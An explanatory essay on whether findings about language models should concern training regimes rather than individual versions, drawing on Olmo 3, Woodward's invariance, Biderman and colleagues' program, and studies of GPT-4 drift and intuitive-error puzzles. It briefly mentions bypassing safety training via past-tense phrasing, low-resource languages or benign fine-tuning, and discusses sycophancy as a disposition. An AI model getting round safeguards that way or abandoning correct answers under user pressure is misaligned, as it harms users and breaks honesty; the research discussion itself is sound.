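# Explaining language model behavior by how models are trained rather than by model version

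## What a claim about a language model can be about

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Chat assistants run on such networks. Researchers who want to know how they behave usually pick one by name, put many questions to it and report what it did. The developer soon replaces that model with another, and the finding may not apply to the new one. One proposed remedy is to make general claims about what produces models: the text they learn from, the training objective, the size of the network and the feedback that shapes it afterwards. Such a claim would apply to any model produced by the same kind of process. To judge the proposal, readers need to know something about how developers make a chat model, because each step produces something that a claim could be about.

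### From random weights to a released model

A network's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers it uses to turn an input into an output. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, comes in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Developers first choose the architecture, which is the number and arrangement of the network's layers. They then typically set the weights at random, so the network initially outputs gibberish.

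In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. The cognitive scientist Sean Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, uses the example "I like my coffee with cream and ___". If the text continues with "sugar", the training program takes the probability *p* that the model gave to "sugar" and computes the loss, −log *p*. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. The program averages the loss over thousands of examples, adjusts the weights slightly to lower it, and moves on to the next batch.

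*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole sequence for its models. The team pretrained them on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained them on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, a stage they call midtraining. Finally, they used another 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on model size, to prepare the models for long documents. The whole sequence took about 47 days for the larger model, on up to 1,024 processors.

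The result is a base model. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that a base model continues whatever text it receives and does not follow instructions. The boundary with the next stage is less sharp than the term suggests. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and worked-out reasoning in the midtraining data, so their base models had already been trained on assistant-like text before they were trained as assistants.

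Post-training consists of all the later stages. It commonly starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example dialogues. These examples show the model how to respond to an instruction, but not which of two acceptable responses is better. Preference training supplies that information. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank answers and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. The chat model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the chat model from drifting too far from its starting point. According to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers,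 without using a reward model or generating new answers during training.

Many developers add reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The model is rewarded for a correct mathematical result or for code that passes its tests, as *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, so the reward doesn't depend on a rater's preferences. Post-training the larger Olmo 3 model took about nine days. Ettinger and colleagues ran each post-training stage several times with different settings.

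Each training stage starts from the weights the previous stage produced. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of the earlier OLMo 2, shows supervised fine-tuning starting from the end of midtraining, DPO from the fine-tuned model, and reinforcement learning from the DPO model. A habit in the finished assistant may therefore have arisen at any stage, and a later stage may have strengthened or weakened it.

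Finally, the developer releases the weights, or paid access to them, under a name, and later releases a successor. How much changes between the two varies. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B uses the same base model as Olmo 3 Think 32B but was trained with reinforcement learning for longer. Another developer's new version may use a new base model. Outsiders cannot tell from the name how much has changed, so they depend on the developer to publish the details.

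### Versions, lineages and instances

A *model version* is a set of weights released under one name and date, such as a dated release of OpenAI's GPT-4o. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved during training; the OLMo 2 study kept one every 1,000 updates during supervised fine-tuning and every 500 during DPO. A *lineage* is a base model and all the models developers train from its weights. Olmo 3 Base has three branches: Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers; Instruct, which answers directly; and RL-Zero, which is trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

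A base model and its post-trained version can behave quite differently. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Simple classifiers could detect the difference from the models' internal states, but the models' answers did not reflect it, and on average post-training made the answers worse at distinguishing the two. When the question was whether a negated statement is true, post-training instead corrected answers that several base models had got wrong. A claim about how "the model" answers a question is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the training stage.

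In such claims, "behavior" means a *disposition*, which is a tendency to respond in a certain way across many prompts, such as giving way to a user who objects. This differs from an ability to do a task, such as solving quadratic equations. Small changes in wording can greatly change a model's output, so Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Psychology*, call for testing many varied prompts before describing a behavior as systematic. They add that some results, such as scores on personality questionnaires, should be attributed to the model with a particular system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), not to the model alone.

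The thing that has the disposition is a model instance, which Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines as a system with an architecture *A*, a set of initial parameters (weights) *θ* and a training dataset *D*. Trott was thinking of the internal mechanisms of pretrained networks, and he allows that other terms could be added. Chat models need at least one more, the post-training *P*, which is an ordered series of stages, each with its own data and objective. The three branches of Olmo 3 then share *A*, *θ* and *D* at a given size, and differ in *P*.

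The initial parameters come from a random number generator, and the number that starts the generator is the *seed*. A program makes the same random choices each time it runs with the same seed. The *training regime* is everything else that determines how a model is made (the architecture, the objective, the data and their order, the scale, the sequence of stages). Two seeds therefore give two runs of one regime. Some models combine more than one run. The midtraining of the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3, for example, consisted of two parallel runs, and the team merged the resulting models into one.

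A claim can generalize over any of these terms by holding some fixed and letting others vary. Trott varied the seed and the size, using nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of small research models trained on the same data. He looked for attention heads (components that draw information from other tokens) that had specialized in the token just before the current one. In every run, these heads appeared after roughly 2 billion tokens of training, but their position in the network differed from seed to seed. So even among near-identical instances, a claim about when the heads appear generalized better than a claim about where they appear.

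As Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a researcher who averages over seeds has decided to treat the details of each run as noise. Other decisions of this kind go unnoticed. Biderman and colleagues observe that where developers disclose their training data, the text is often at least 90% English, yet papers on the resulting models usually present their findings as facts about language models in general. Such claims cover models trained mainly on other languages, although the evidence comes from models trained mainly on English.

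### One finding at three levels

In an invented example, a researcher asks the March version of a chat model called K 400 factual questions, and K answers all of them correctly. After each answer, the user wrongly replies that it must be something else, and K gives up its correct answer 160 times. In a control condition, the user only asks K to repeat itself, and K changes its answer 12 times. Researchers call this trait sycophancy, which means giving way to what the user says or seems to want even when this makes the answer less accurate. Finding out where sycophancy comes from in real models requires measurement, which this example does not provide.

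"This version agrees with users" is a claim about a single set of weights. A second round of questions, put to the same weights, would refute it if K kept its answers as often after objections as in the control condition. The behavior of K's June successor neither supports nor refutes it. Once the developer withdraws the March version and keeps the weights private, outsiders can no longer test the claim.

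"Chat models agree with users" is a claim about a population, but it doesn't specify which models it covers. It might mean every chat model or most of them, and it might include only those on sale today or also those of 2030. A single chat model that sticks to its correct answers would refute the claim about every model, but refuting the claim about most models requires a sample. Trott's discussion of samples and populations applies here. Existing models are not a representative sample of possible models, because particular commercial and research interests determined which ones were built. Ten assistants from three companies may also share data or methods, in which case they are fewer than ten independent cases.

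The claim "preference training on ratings that favor agreement raises agreement" covers any model, past or future, that goes through preference training with such ratings. Refuting it is more involved because it describes a difference between two conditions. A researcher could take one checkpoint from the end of supervised fine-tuning and train two copies, one on ratings that favor agreement and one on ratings that don't, with everything else equal. If both copies agreed equally often across several seeds, the claim would be false for those conditions.

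A chat model that never gives way does not refute this training claim, because its raters may not have favored agreement, or a later stage of training may have removed the effect. A base model that agrees with everybody does not refute it either, since "raises" does not mean "is the only source of". K's 160 reversals do not establish the claim, because they come from one finished model and include no comparison between kinds of ratings. Applying the claim to K also requires knowing what K's raters preferred, which the developer may never have published.

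### Scope and invariance

None of these sentences is a law of nature. On an old view in philosophy, only laws explain, and a law is a generalization without exceptions. Most of biology, psychology and economics would fail that test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Ceteris Paribus Laws* ("other things being equal") lists three responses. One can accept that these sciences do not explain, deny that explanation needs universal laws, or extend the word "law" to generalizations with exceptions.

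The philosopher James Woodward argues in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000) that explanation requires invariance rather than laws. A generalization is invariant if it would continue to hold while certain other things change, and the range of changes it survives is its domain of invariance. Some of these changes affect only background conditions, and even a generalization that explains nothing can survive them. Woodward's example is "All the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on January 8, 1999 are dimes", which stays true whatever the position of Mars. It is more important that a generalization survive interventions, which are changes to a variable that the generalization itself mentions. An intervention on *X* changes *X* from outside so that any resulting change in *Y* comes about through *X* alone. A penny that someone drops into the pocket does not become a dime,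 so the generalization about the coins fails under this intervention and explains nothing about any coin. Similarly, a falling barometer precedes a storm, but nailing its needle to a low reading will not cause one.

In the training claim, *X* is how much the ratings favor agreement and *Y* is how often the model gives way. Changing only how much the ratings favor agreement would be an intervention. Hiring new raters might not be, because they could also prefer shorter answers, and length could separately affect agreement. The size of the network, the language and the pretraining text are background conditions.

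Woodward distinguishes invariance from scope, which is how many systems, or kinds of system, a generalization describes. An equation for the pull of one particular type of spring has a tiny scope, but it can still hold over a wide range of extensions, and its narrow scope doesn't make it a worse explanation of that spring's behavior. Similarly, the claim about K covers only one version, but K might give way on every topic and under every phrasing, and an experimenter can intervene on the user's message. A claim about all chat models could have a vast scope and still fail as soon as companies changed how they collect ratings. Woodward also notes that an equation true of both plastic and copper springs gains scope but no invariance if there is no sensible way to turn a plastic spring into a copper one. By the same reasoning, finding a trait in two companies' models widens a claim's scope without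 testing its invariance, which can be tested by altering one ingredient of a training run.

Invariance in this sense comes in degrees, and Woodward (2018), in *Laws*, treated laws of nature as generalizations that stay stable under various kinds of change. But Lange (1999), in *Laws, Counterfactuals, Stability, and Degrees of Lawhood*, saw no continuum between laws and accidental truths. He granted that accidental truths can have some stability but held that laws have a special kind.

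On Woodward's account, a generalization can explain cases within its domain even if it fails outside it. The ideal gas law breaks down at extremely high pressures but still explains how an ordinary gas behaves when heated. The generalization doesn't have to state the exact limits of its domain, and researchers don't have to know them in advance. For example, Mendel's law of segregation says that each gene of a pair has an even chance of reaching a reproductive cell. A gene for taillessness in house mice violates this law, and biologists often have to check case by case whether a population conforms to it. The training claim might likewise fail in very small networks, or after long reinforcement learning on mathematics, and still explain agreement elsewhere. Its defenders would have to report the network sizes, languages and kinds of ratings they had tested.

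## The case for theories of training and the case for studying individual models

Some researchers want the whole field to look for explanations like the claim that ratings favoring agreement make a model agree more. Biderman and colleagues argue in a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning that a science of AI has to explain how training produces behavior, and that researchers focus too much on finished models. The case for studying finished models is that people use them, and that outsiders seldom know how developers trained them.

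### Models as snapshots

Biderman and colleagues criticize AI developers for working like film crews who leave mistakes for the editors to fix "in post". Developers train models on huge amounts of lightly curated text, then try to remove unwanted behavior. For instance, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men when users asked for a "CEO". OpenAI responded by secretly adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which made the pictures more varied but did not change the model's bias. The safety training of chat models is also fragile. Researchers have bypassed it by phrasing requests in the past tense or in a language with little training text, and even fine-tuning on harmless data can undo it.

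They propose to treat a released model as a snapshot of a changing system, taken when its developer stopped training it. Naomi Saphra, one of the authors, had earlier compared this approach to evolutionary explanation in biology. They consider it more scientific to ask why a model developed a behavior than why it gave a certain answer, though the second question can still help the company that sells the model. On their view, the behavior is explained by the data, the objective, the architecture and the course of training. The same process could have produced other models, for instance from another seed, so an account of the process applies to all of them rather than to a single set of weights.

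How many models a theory of training covers depends on how it describes the training process. A description that fixes every setting and the order of every document covers only reruns with new seeds. The description "next-token prediction on web text, then preference training" covers most chat models of 2023, but a researcher could infer very little from it about any of them. A claim about training can therefore apply to more models than a claim about weights, but this doesn't settle whether any description of training both covers many models and gives definite predictions.

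The idea predates chat assistants. In 2019, Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, while what it learns is stored in millions of weights. Because the code is far easier to understand than the weights, they argued that we may understand a trained network through its objective, learning rule and architecture. Their main interest was the brain, and they conjectured that its rules of development and learning may be easier to understand than the resulting connections and tuning.

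This argument is weaker for language models. The hundred lines of code don't include the training images, and for a language model the data are by far the largest part of the training regime. Nobody can read all the text Olmo 3 was trained on, any more than they can read its weights. A person can also understand every line of the code without knowing which photographs the network will get wrong. Biderman and colleagues count data among the causes of behavior, and they want researchers to be able to predict what a training recipe will produce as well as understand it.

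### Predicting, intervening and designing

Biderman and colleagues measure progress by three abilities, each harder than the one before. The first is predicting a property of a model from its training setup before the run ends, and ideally before it begins. The second is intervening, which means noticing during training that the model is acquiring an unwanted property and changing course, for example by altering the data when the model starts to memorize sensitive text. The third is designing a training procedure that reliably produces properties chosen in advance.

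Developers can already predict a model's final pretraining loss well from its size and computing budget, using scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier training runs. Companies use these predictions to plan runs and to notice early when one goes wrong. In a conference abstract, Biderman and colleagues credit scaling laws with reaching the first level, and only for loss. Design is much further off. For example, a developer might want an image generator to show women in each profession at the rate found in American labor statistics. The developer would need to know what share of the training images should show women. Using the target share does not work, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that does.

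Biderman and colleagues see more progress in research on memorization, the verbatim reproduction of training text. The team behind the Pythia models predicted, before running any experiment, that a model would more often memorize text that appeared late in training. In their first experiments, order made no difference. Later researchers used better methods and found the predicted effect. Biderman and colleagues want claims like this one because it concerns the course of training and researchers can test it on one model after another. But without training a large model, nobody can yet predict which passages it will memorize.

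Proponents add that the three abilities are signs of understanding but do not amount to it. A developer could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs, or find a good procedure by trying enough configurations, without knowing why it works. The program therefore still needs a further test for a theory, and Woodward's requirement of invariance under intervention could serve as one.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) make a related case in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They expect a "learning mechanics" of neural networks, with equations for training comparable to those of physics. They see the obstacle as the complicated interactions among a network's architecture, data, objective and learning rule, since researchers can specify each of these exactly and record every weight at every moment. They hope to describe only coarse averages and expect the theory to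 fail outside a stated range of conditions, as theories in physics do.

*Quick Paper Review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that such theory has yielded little of practical use. The reviewer grants one exception, the rules for carrying training settings over from small networks to large ones, but adds that engineers could have found these by experiment or with simple toy models. The reviewer also points out that learning mechanics cannot help anyone understand the algorithms inside a particular network, let alone audit the network. Many people outside the field want this most, but Simon and colleagues leave it to other methods.

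### Facts about one model

Psychologists distinguish *nomothetic* research, which looks for general laws, from *idiographic* research, which describes an individual case. Trott applies the distinction to language models. A researcher who only wants to know which components of one model perform a function can stop after finding them, but making a general claim also requires asking what carries over to other models.

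For many purposes, only one model matters. A hospital needs to know whether the assistant it has licensed will stop recommending a correct dose when a nurse objects. A general law about the effects of preference training would help only if the assistant conformed to it, and the hospital would have to test the assistant to find out. Regulators are in a similar position. The European Union's AI Act, for example, gives companies duties concerning the particular models they put on the market.

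Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, advise against using closed commercial models in most research, but they make an exception for studying how these systems affect people. Hundreds of millions of people talk to them, so this research should generally examine the systems people use. A single demonstration that a deployed model does something harmful can also matter immediately, whether or not other models do the same.

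Models differ enough to make individual study worthwhile. *Machine individuality* (2026) analyzed language models' ratings of words on 14 scales, such as how positive a word is or how strongly it suggests a gender, with about 5.4 million ratings per scale. Differences between words that the models agreed on made up 32.1% of the variation in ratings. Another 16.9% on average was idiosyncrasy, where a model rated a particular word higher or lower than the consensus and its own general leaning would suggest. Idiosyncrasy's share ranged from 4.8% for positivity to 34.0% for gender. A model's idiosyncrasies on one scale also predicted its idiosyncrasies on the others better than other models' idiosyncrasies did.

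Research on style has a related problem. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) raises the concern that studies of "AI language" have drawn almost exclusively on ChatGPT. If so, they describe one system's idiolect, the linguistic term for an individual speaker's language. They may not even describe a single system, since OpenAI has run ChatGPT on a long series of models.

Such differences do not count against theories of training. Released models usually differ in data, size, post-training and seed all at once, so the 16.9% is not enough to identify which of these is responsible. If the data cause the differences, a good theory of training should explain them. If chance events within a run cause them, the theory could at best predict the range of outcomes, and anyone interested in one model would have to test that model.

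Idiographic questions, which concern a particular model, also arise about training. Biderman and colleagues give the example of data attribution, the attempt to find the training examples responsible for a behavior. One method estimates what would happen if developers reshuffled the data and trained again. Another estimates how each example affected the model in the run that actually happened. An investigator who wants to know why a released chatbot recites somebody's home address needs the history of that chatbot. Studying training is therefore a separate choice from seeking general laws, although people who argue for theories of training tend to present the two together. A researcher can trace how a single model came to behave as it does, or look for regularities among finished models without knowing how developers made them.

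### Undisclosed regimes

The people who train a model can observe everything that Simon and colleagues want to measure, but outsiders usually cannot. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) reports that leading developers scored an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Training data and training compute were among the subjects they disclosed least about. Some of the fall may be due to changes in the index, which added indicators and rated companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The 13 companies fell into three clusters, at around 75, 35 and 15 points (Stanford, 2025).

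Outsiders studying a closed product cannot be sure that a behavior comes from the language model. As Michaelov and colleagues explain, the product may combine the model with a hidden system prompt, filters, web search and other components. Researchers with access to the weights can run the model alone. Studying the role of training data often requires the data and the checkpoints as well. The most open models that Michaelov and colleagues list, Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM, come with both, but far fewer people use these models than use the large commercial assistants.

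A scientific law about training can still be true when developers keep their training methods secret, and researchers can test it on open models. But they can't apply it to a closed model, because they don't know whether the model meets the law's conditions. The model's developer could apply it privately, and legal disclosure requirements could let more people do so. Until then, a hospital or regulator assessing a closed model has to examine that model directly.

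### Regimes that go out of use

Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research with language models, warns that evidence for the reliability of a measurement expires with each new version. A claim about a training regime should last longer, since several versions can share one, but regimes also change. The chat assistants of 2023 typically finished with preference training, and from late 2024 developers added long stages of reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. If a researcher had shown in 2023 that training on ratings that favor agreement makes models agree more, nobody could have assumed that the effect would persist, or stay the same size, after the new stage was added.

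The older result would still be true of the conditions in which the researcher tested it. Unlike a claim about a closed version that has been withdrawn, it would also remain testable, because anyone with the recipe and enough computing power could repeat the old training. But researchers could not apply the result to current models until someone repeated the experiment with the new stage included. If developers changed their methods faster than researchers could run these experiments, theories of training would always describe the previous generation of models.

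### Four rival views

Biderman and colleagues respond to four objections, and their answers vary in strength. They do not discuss two others, secrecy and the short life of training regimes.

Many developers think engineering is enough, because trial, measurement and correction have produced better systems year after year. Biderman and colleagues acknowledge this success but reply that without theory developers can't anticipate failures, that fixes often don't carry over to new situations, and that success at one scale doesn't reliably predict success at the next. Safety training is fragile, which supports their point about fixes. But their best example of prediction is the scaling law for loss, which developers found through engineering, by fitting curves to many training runs. To refute the developers' view, they would need a case in which an explanation of training predicted something that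 curve fitting had missed. The result about late-learned text is a candidate, but it concerns memorization, and developers could probably have found it by trial and error.

Others believe that networks are too complex for theory, or that chance plays too large a part in training. Biderman and colleagues respond by pointing to known regularities in training, and to thermodynamics and genetics, which handle chance statistically. This is a good response to the claim that no theory is possible, but a weaker one to doubts about a theory of dispositions, because the regularities they cite mostly concern loss, memorization and the order in which networks learn simple patterns. Averages can also mislead. Biderman and colleagues themselves mention evidence that runs with different seeds fall into separate clusters near the point where an ability emerges, so a mean over those runs may describe none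 of them.

Another objection is that people have tried for decades to develop theories of training and have mostly failed. According to *Quick Paper Review*, Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning's success is recent and the total effort so far is small. That is a reason to keep trying, but not evidence of how much progress to expect.

A newer view is that AI systems will do the research, and that people need not understand the results if the models keep improving. Biderman and colleagues object that this confuses optimization with understanding and would only speed up the production of systems whose failures nobody can explain. Their objection applies to automated research that produces only better models, but an automated system could also run the hundreds of controlled training comparisons that a theory needs and report them in terms people can follow. Simon and colleagues expect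 people and AI to do research together for a time, and they argue that theory may help people oversee systems more capable than themselves. *Quick Paper Review* calls this their weakest reply, largely because the reviewer doubts that current theory is useful.

People who work on safety often argue that they cannot wait for theory when companies are releasing models now. Biderman and colleagues accept that short-term measures are necessary and offer the science of training as a supplement. They add that many recurring failures, such as users' tricks for getting around safety training, result directly from fixing problems after the fact. Showing this would require evidence that models with safety built into pretraining fail less often than models fixed afterward. Calling the science of training a supplement also avoids the question of priorities, since researchers and computing power are limited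 and a team that spends a year on training experiments cannot spend that year testing the model about to be released.

### How abstract a law of training can be

Much of this dispute depends on whether any description of training can be general enough to still apply when methods change and specific enough to predict behavior. "Models reproduce patterns in their training data" will probably hold for any method, but it doesn't predict how often a new assistant will give in to a user. An exact figure for one developer's raters, base model and settings might predict that well but become useless when the method next changes.

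The same problem arises in research on the internal mechanisms of networks. Biderman and colleagues cite a study of circuits, the groups of components that jointly perform a task, across checkpoints and model sizes. The general mechanisms stayed the same while the individual neurons involved changed, so a claim about a specific neuron in a specific layer was at the wrong level. Nobody has settled what the right level is for theories of training. Trott, who supports the program, thinks the field is too young for much confidence about this and recommends working at several levels.

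Researchers could try to make the claim about agreement more general by dropping the raters. The claim would then be that any training stage that rewards agreement with the user increases agreement. This version could cover reinforcement learning as well as preference training, and researchers could measure how often the rewarded answers side with the user. But a stage made up of mathematics problems may contain no user opinions to side with. The claim would then predict nothing about that stage, and researchers would need another law about how habits from solving problems carry over into conversation.

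Some think such a law will have to come from a theory of data. A reader of *Quick Paper Review* argued in the comments that the difficulty of connecting sophisticated learning theory to leading language models is evidence for this, because the missing structure must lie in the data. The reader admitted that existing ideas about that structure are too vague to test easily. The reviewer replied that the learning procedure must matter too, since a rock learns nothing from the same data, and questioned why anyone should assume that an adequate explanation exists. Loss depends in a simple way on a few quantities that developers can measure in almost any training regime, but only experiments across several regimes can establish whether sycophancy does too.

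## Repeating old studies on new versions

One argument for theories of training is that findings about individual models soon go out of date. Researchers can check this by asking newer models the questions from an old study. Three periods can differ widely: how long anyone can query a model, how long researchers keep using it, and how long a finding about it stays true of its successors. For example, a company may withdraw a model even though its successors behave just as it did. Successors may also behave quite differently from a model that anyone can still download.

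### Access and use

Once a developer withdraws a closed model, researchers can no longer use it. In 2023, OpenAI kept dated versions of its models available for only a few months (Narayanan and Kapoor, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, 2023). Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that guarantees both that users can choose an exact version and that it will stay available. Researchers who save a copy of a model's open weights avoid this problem, although differences in hardware and software can still change their results.

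In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) measured how long researchers use a model by tracking 62 language models through about 108,000 papers that cite them. She counted a paper as using a model only if the model helped produce the paper's results, which was true of about 22,500 papers. A model's time to peak is its age when use is highest, and its lifespan is how long use stays above half of that peak. Among the 57 models whose use had risen and then fallen, time to peak was 27% shorter and lifespan was 23% shorter with each later release year.

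A 23% annual reduction leaves about 46% of the original lifespan after three years. A typical lifespan of four years would fall to about 22 months for models released three years later. The data end in 2025, so they include the peak in use of a model released in 2023 only if it came early. This might exaggerate the trend, but Trišović excluded models whose use was still rising, and the estimate fell only modestly when she required a longer period of observation.

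A model's release year predicted its lifespan in research better than its openness did. Open weights keep a model available, but they don't seem to keep researchers interested in it for much longer. Researchers may leave a model because a newer one is cheaper or more capable, so a short lifespan is not evidence that their findings about the old one have become false.

### Distance from the frontier

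Many papers are already out of date when they are published. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. They compared each paper's strongest model with the most capable model available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it grew by about 4 points a year.

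The size of this gap is less certain than its existence. Most papers don't give the date of their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Papers also often name models vaguely. Gringras and Salahshoor counted 810 papers, out of 8,775 from 2025, whose strongest model was GPT-3.5 or older. Only 174 of the 810 named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3, and most of the others gave only the name "ChatGPT", which makes an exact repeat impossible.

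Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested, and this became more common over the period. They caution that results from models behind the frontier aren't necessarily wrong. They reran none of the studies, so they don't know whether any given result would change with a newer model.

Few researchers seem to repeat their tests on newer models. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 recent studies. In 35 of them, at least one of the model families tested already had a newer model when the study appeared. Only three studies clearly reran some of their tests on a newer model. Iacono chose the studies for variety, so these numbers don't estimate how common reruns are across the field.

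### Intuitive errors that grew and then vanished

One finding that did not hold on newer versions came from puzzles that tempt people into a wrong answer. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to see whether people stop to think. In one puzzle, a potato and a camera together cost $1.40, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The tempting answer for the camera's price is 40 cents, but the correct answer is 20 cents. Other puzzles involve workers who finish several jobs in parallel, or a population that doubles every day.

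Models might have memorized the original puzzles, so the team wrote 150 new ones and gave them to several hundred people and to OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-4. The team sorted the answers into correct, intuitive (the tempting mistake) and atypical (any other mistake). The smallest models mostly gave atypical answers, such as "a lot" when the question asked for a number of days. Models up to GPT-3-babbage gave intuitive answers less than 5% of the time, compared with 21% for the larger GPT-3-curie, 70% to 90% for the largest GPT-3 models (the davinci family), and 55% for people.

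The next releases reversed the trend toward more of these humanlike errors in larger models. GPT-3-davinci-003, the last davinci model, had given 80% intuitive and 5% correct answers. ChatGPT-3.5 gave 15% intuitive and 59% correct answers, and ChatGPT-4 gave no intuitive answers and 96% correct ones. People answered 38% correctly. Anyone who had tested only the earlier models could have concluded that larger models make more of these errors. Some inverse scaling results, in which larger models do worse on a test, have reversed in a similar way.

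Hagendorff and colleagues considered two explanations. One is that the newer models worked through the puzzles in writing before answering. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote out some reasoning in 97% of its answers and ChatGPT-4 in 85%, while davinci-003 never did. When the team told davinci-003 to use algebra, its intuitive answers fell from 80% to 29%, but its correct answers rose only to 28% because it often reasoned badly. The ChatGPT models still solved most of the puzzles when told to give the shortest possible answer without explaining it. ChatGPT-3.5's share of correct answers did not change significantly, and ChatGPT-4's fell only from 95% to 88%.

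The other explanation is that the newer models had already learned from similar puzzles. To test whether examples could have this effect, the team put solved puzzles in the prompt before asking davinci-003 a new one of the same type. Its accuracy rose from 2% to 92% after two examples on puzzles about parallel work, from 12% to 92% after seven on puzzles about doubling, and from 0% to about 78% after thirty on puzzles about prices. The examples didn't change the model's weights, so the experiment shows that seeing similar puzzles could remove the errors, but not that OpenAI had trained the newer models on such puzzles.

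A companion paper, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, found that the errors were not unique to OpenAI's models. BLOOM gave intuitive answers 56% of the time and LLaMA 63%. The errors seemed to depend on familiar wording. When the researchers removed the phrase "more than" from the price puzzles, a change that also made the puzzles easier, davinci-003 solved all of them.

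Larger models made more intuitive errors in one series of models, but this trend reversed when OpenAI changed how it made them. OpenAI published too little about these changes for outsiders to tell which one caused the reversal. The reversal refutes the claim that larger models always make more intuitive errors, but a narrower claim about models trained as the davinci family was could still be true.

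### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

A model can also change without getting a new name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on eight tasks. Scores in the revised paper are percentages. For sensitive and opinion questions, the score is the share that the model answered directly, whatever the answer was.

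| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling primes from composites | 84.0 | 51.1 | 49.6 | 76.2 |
| Counting "happy" numbers | 83.6 | 35.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Answering sensitive questions | 21.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Answering opinion surveys | 97.6 | 23.4 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| Questions that need several facts | 1.2 | 37.8 | 22.8 | 14.0 |
| Code that works as delivered | 52.0 | 10.0 | 22.0 | 2.0 |
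| US medical licensing exam | 86.6 | 82.1 | 54.3 | 54.7 |
| Visual puzzles | 24.6 | 27.2 | 10.9 | 14.3 |

Some difference between two runs is normal, because a model may answer the same question differently when asked again. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, therefore count a replication as successful if it recovers the same distribution of results, even if individual answers differ. The changes in GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were much larger than this normal variation. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Chen and colleagues found that answers from the same version disagreed in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. Between March and June, 67.6% of GPT-4's final answers about happy numbers changed.

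The result about prime numbers attracted the most attention. The first version of the paper tested GPT-4 on 500 numbers, all of them prime, and its accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, as Scientific American reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that these readers were confusing capability with behavior. A model that always answers "prime" gets a perfect score on such a test without doing any mathematics. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always "composite". In their view, all four versions were equally bad at the task.

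Narayanan and Kapoor similarly objected that the code test ignored whether the code itself was correct. The June GPT-4 added text around its programs, so they no longer ran as delivered, and the test counted this against the model. In the revised paper, Chen and colleagues count an answer as a success only if it runs directly and passes unit tests, so correct code can still fail because of the added text.

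The revised paper added 500 composite numbers, and its results only partly support the reply. Going by the percentages Chen and colleagues report, the March GPT-4 correctly identified 488 of the 500 primes and 352 of the 500 composites, so it was not simply guessing "prime". The June version identified 12 primes and 499 composites. One likely reason for the disagreement is that the two groups chose composites differently. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites in a range, which includes many even numbers, and the March version rejected 16450 because it is even. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded every number with a factor below 30.

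Much of the drop came from a change in how GPT-4 responded to the instruction to think step by step. In March the instruction raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, but in June it made almost no difference because the model did not follow it. The average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. The model's disposition to write out steps when asked had weakened, and accuracy fell with it. To find out whether the June version had also lost an ability, researchers would need a prompt that got it to write out its steps.

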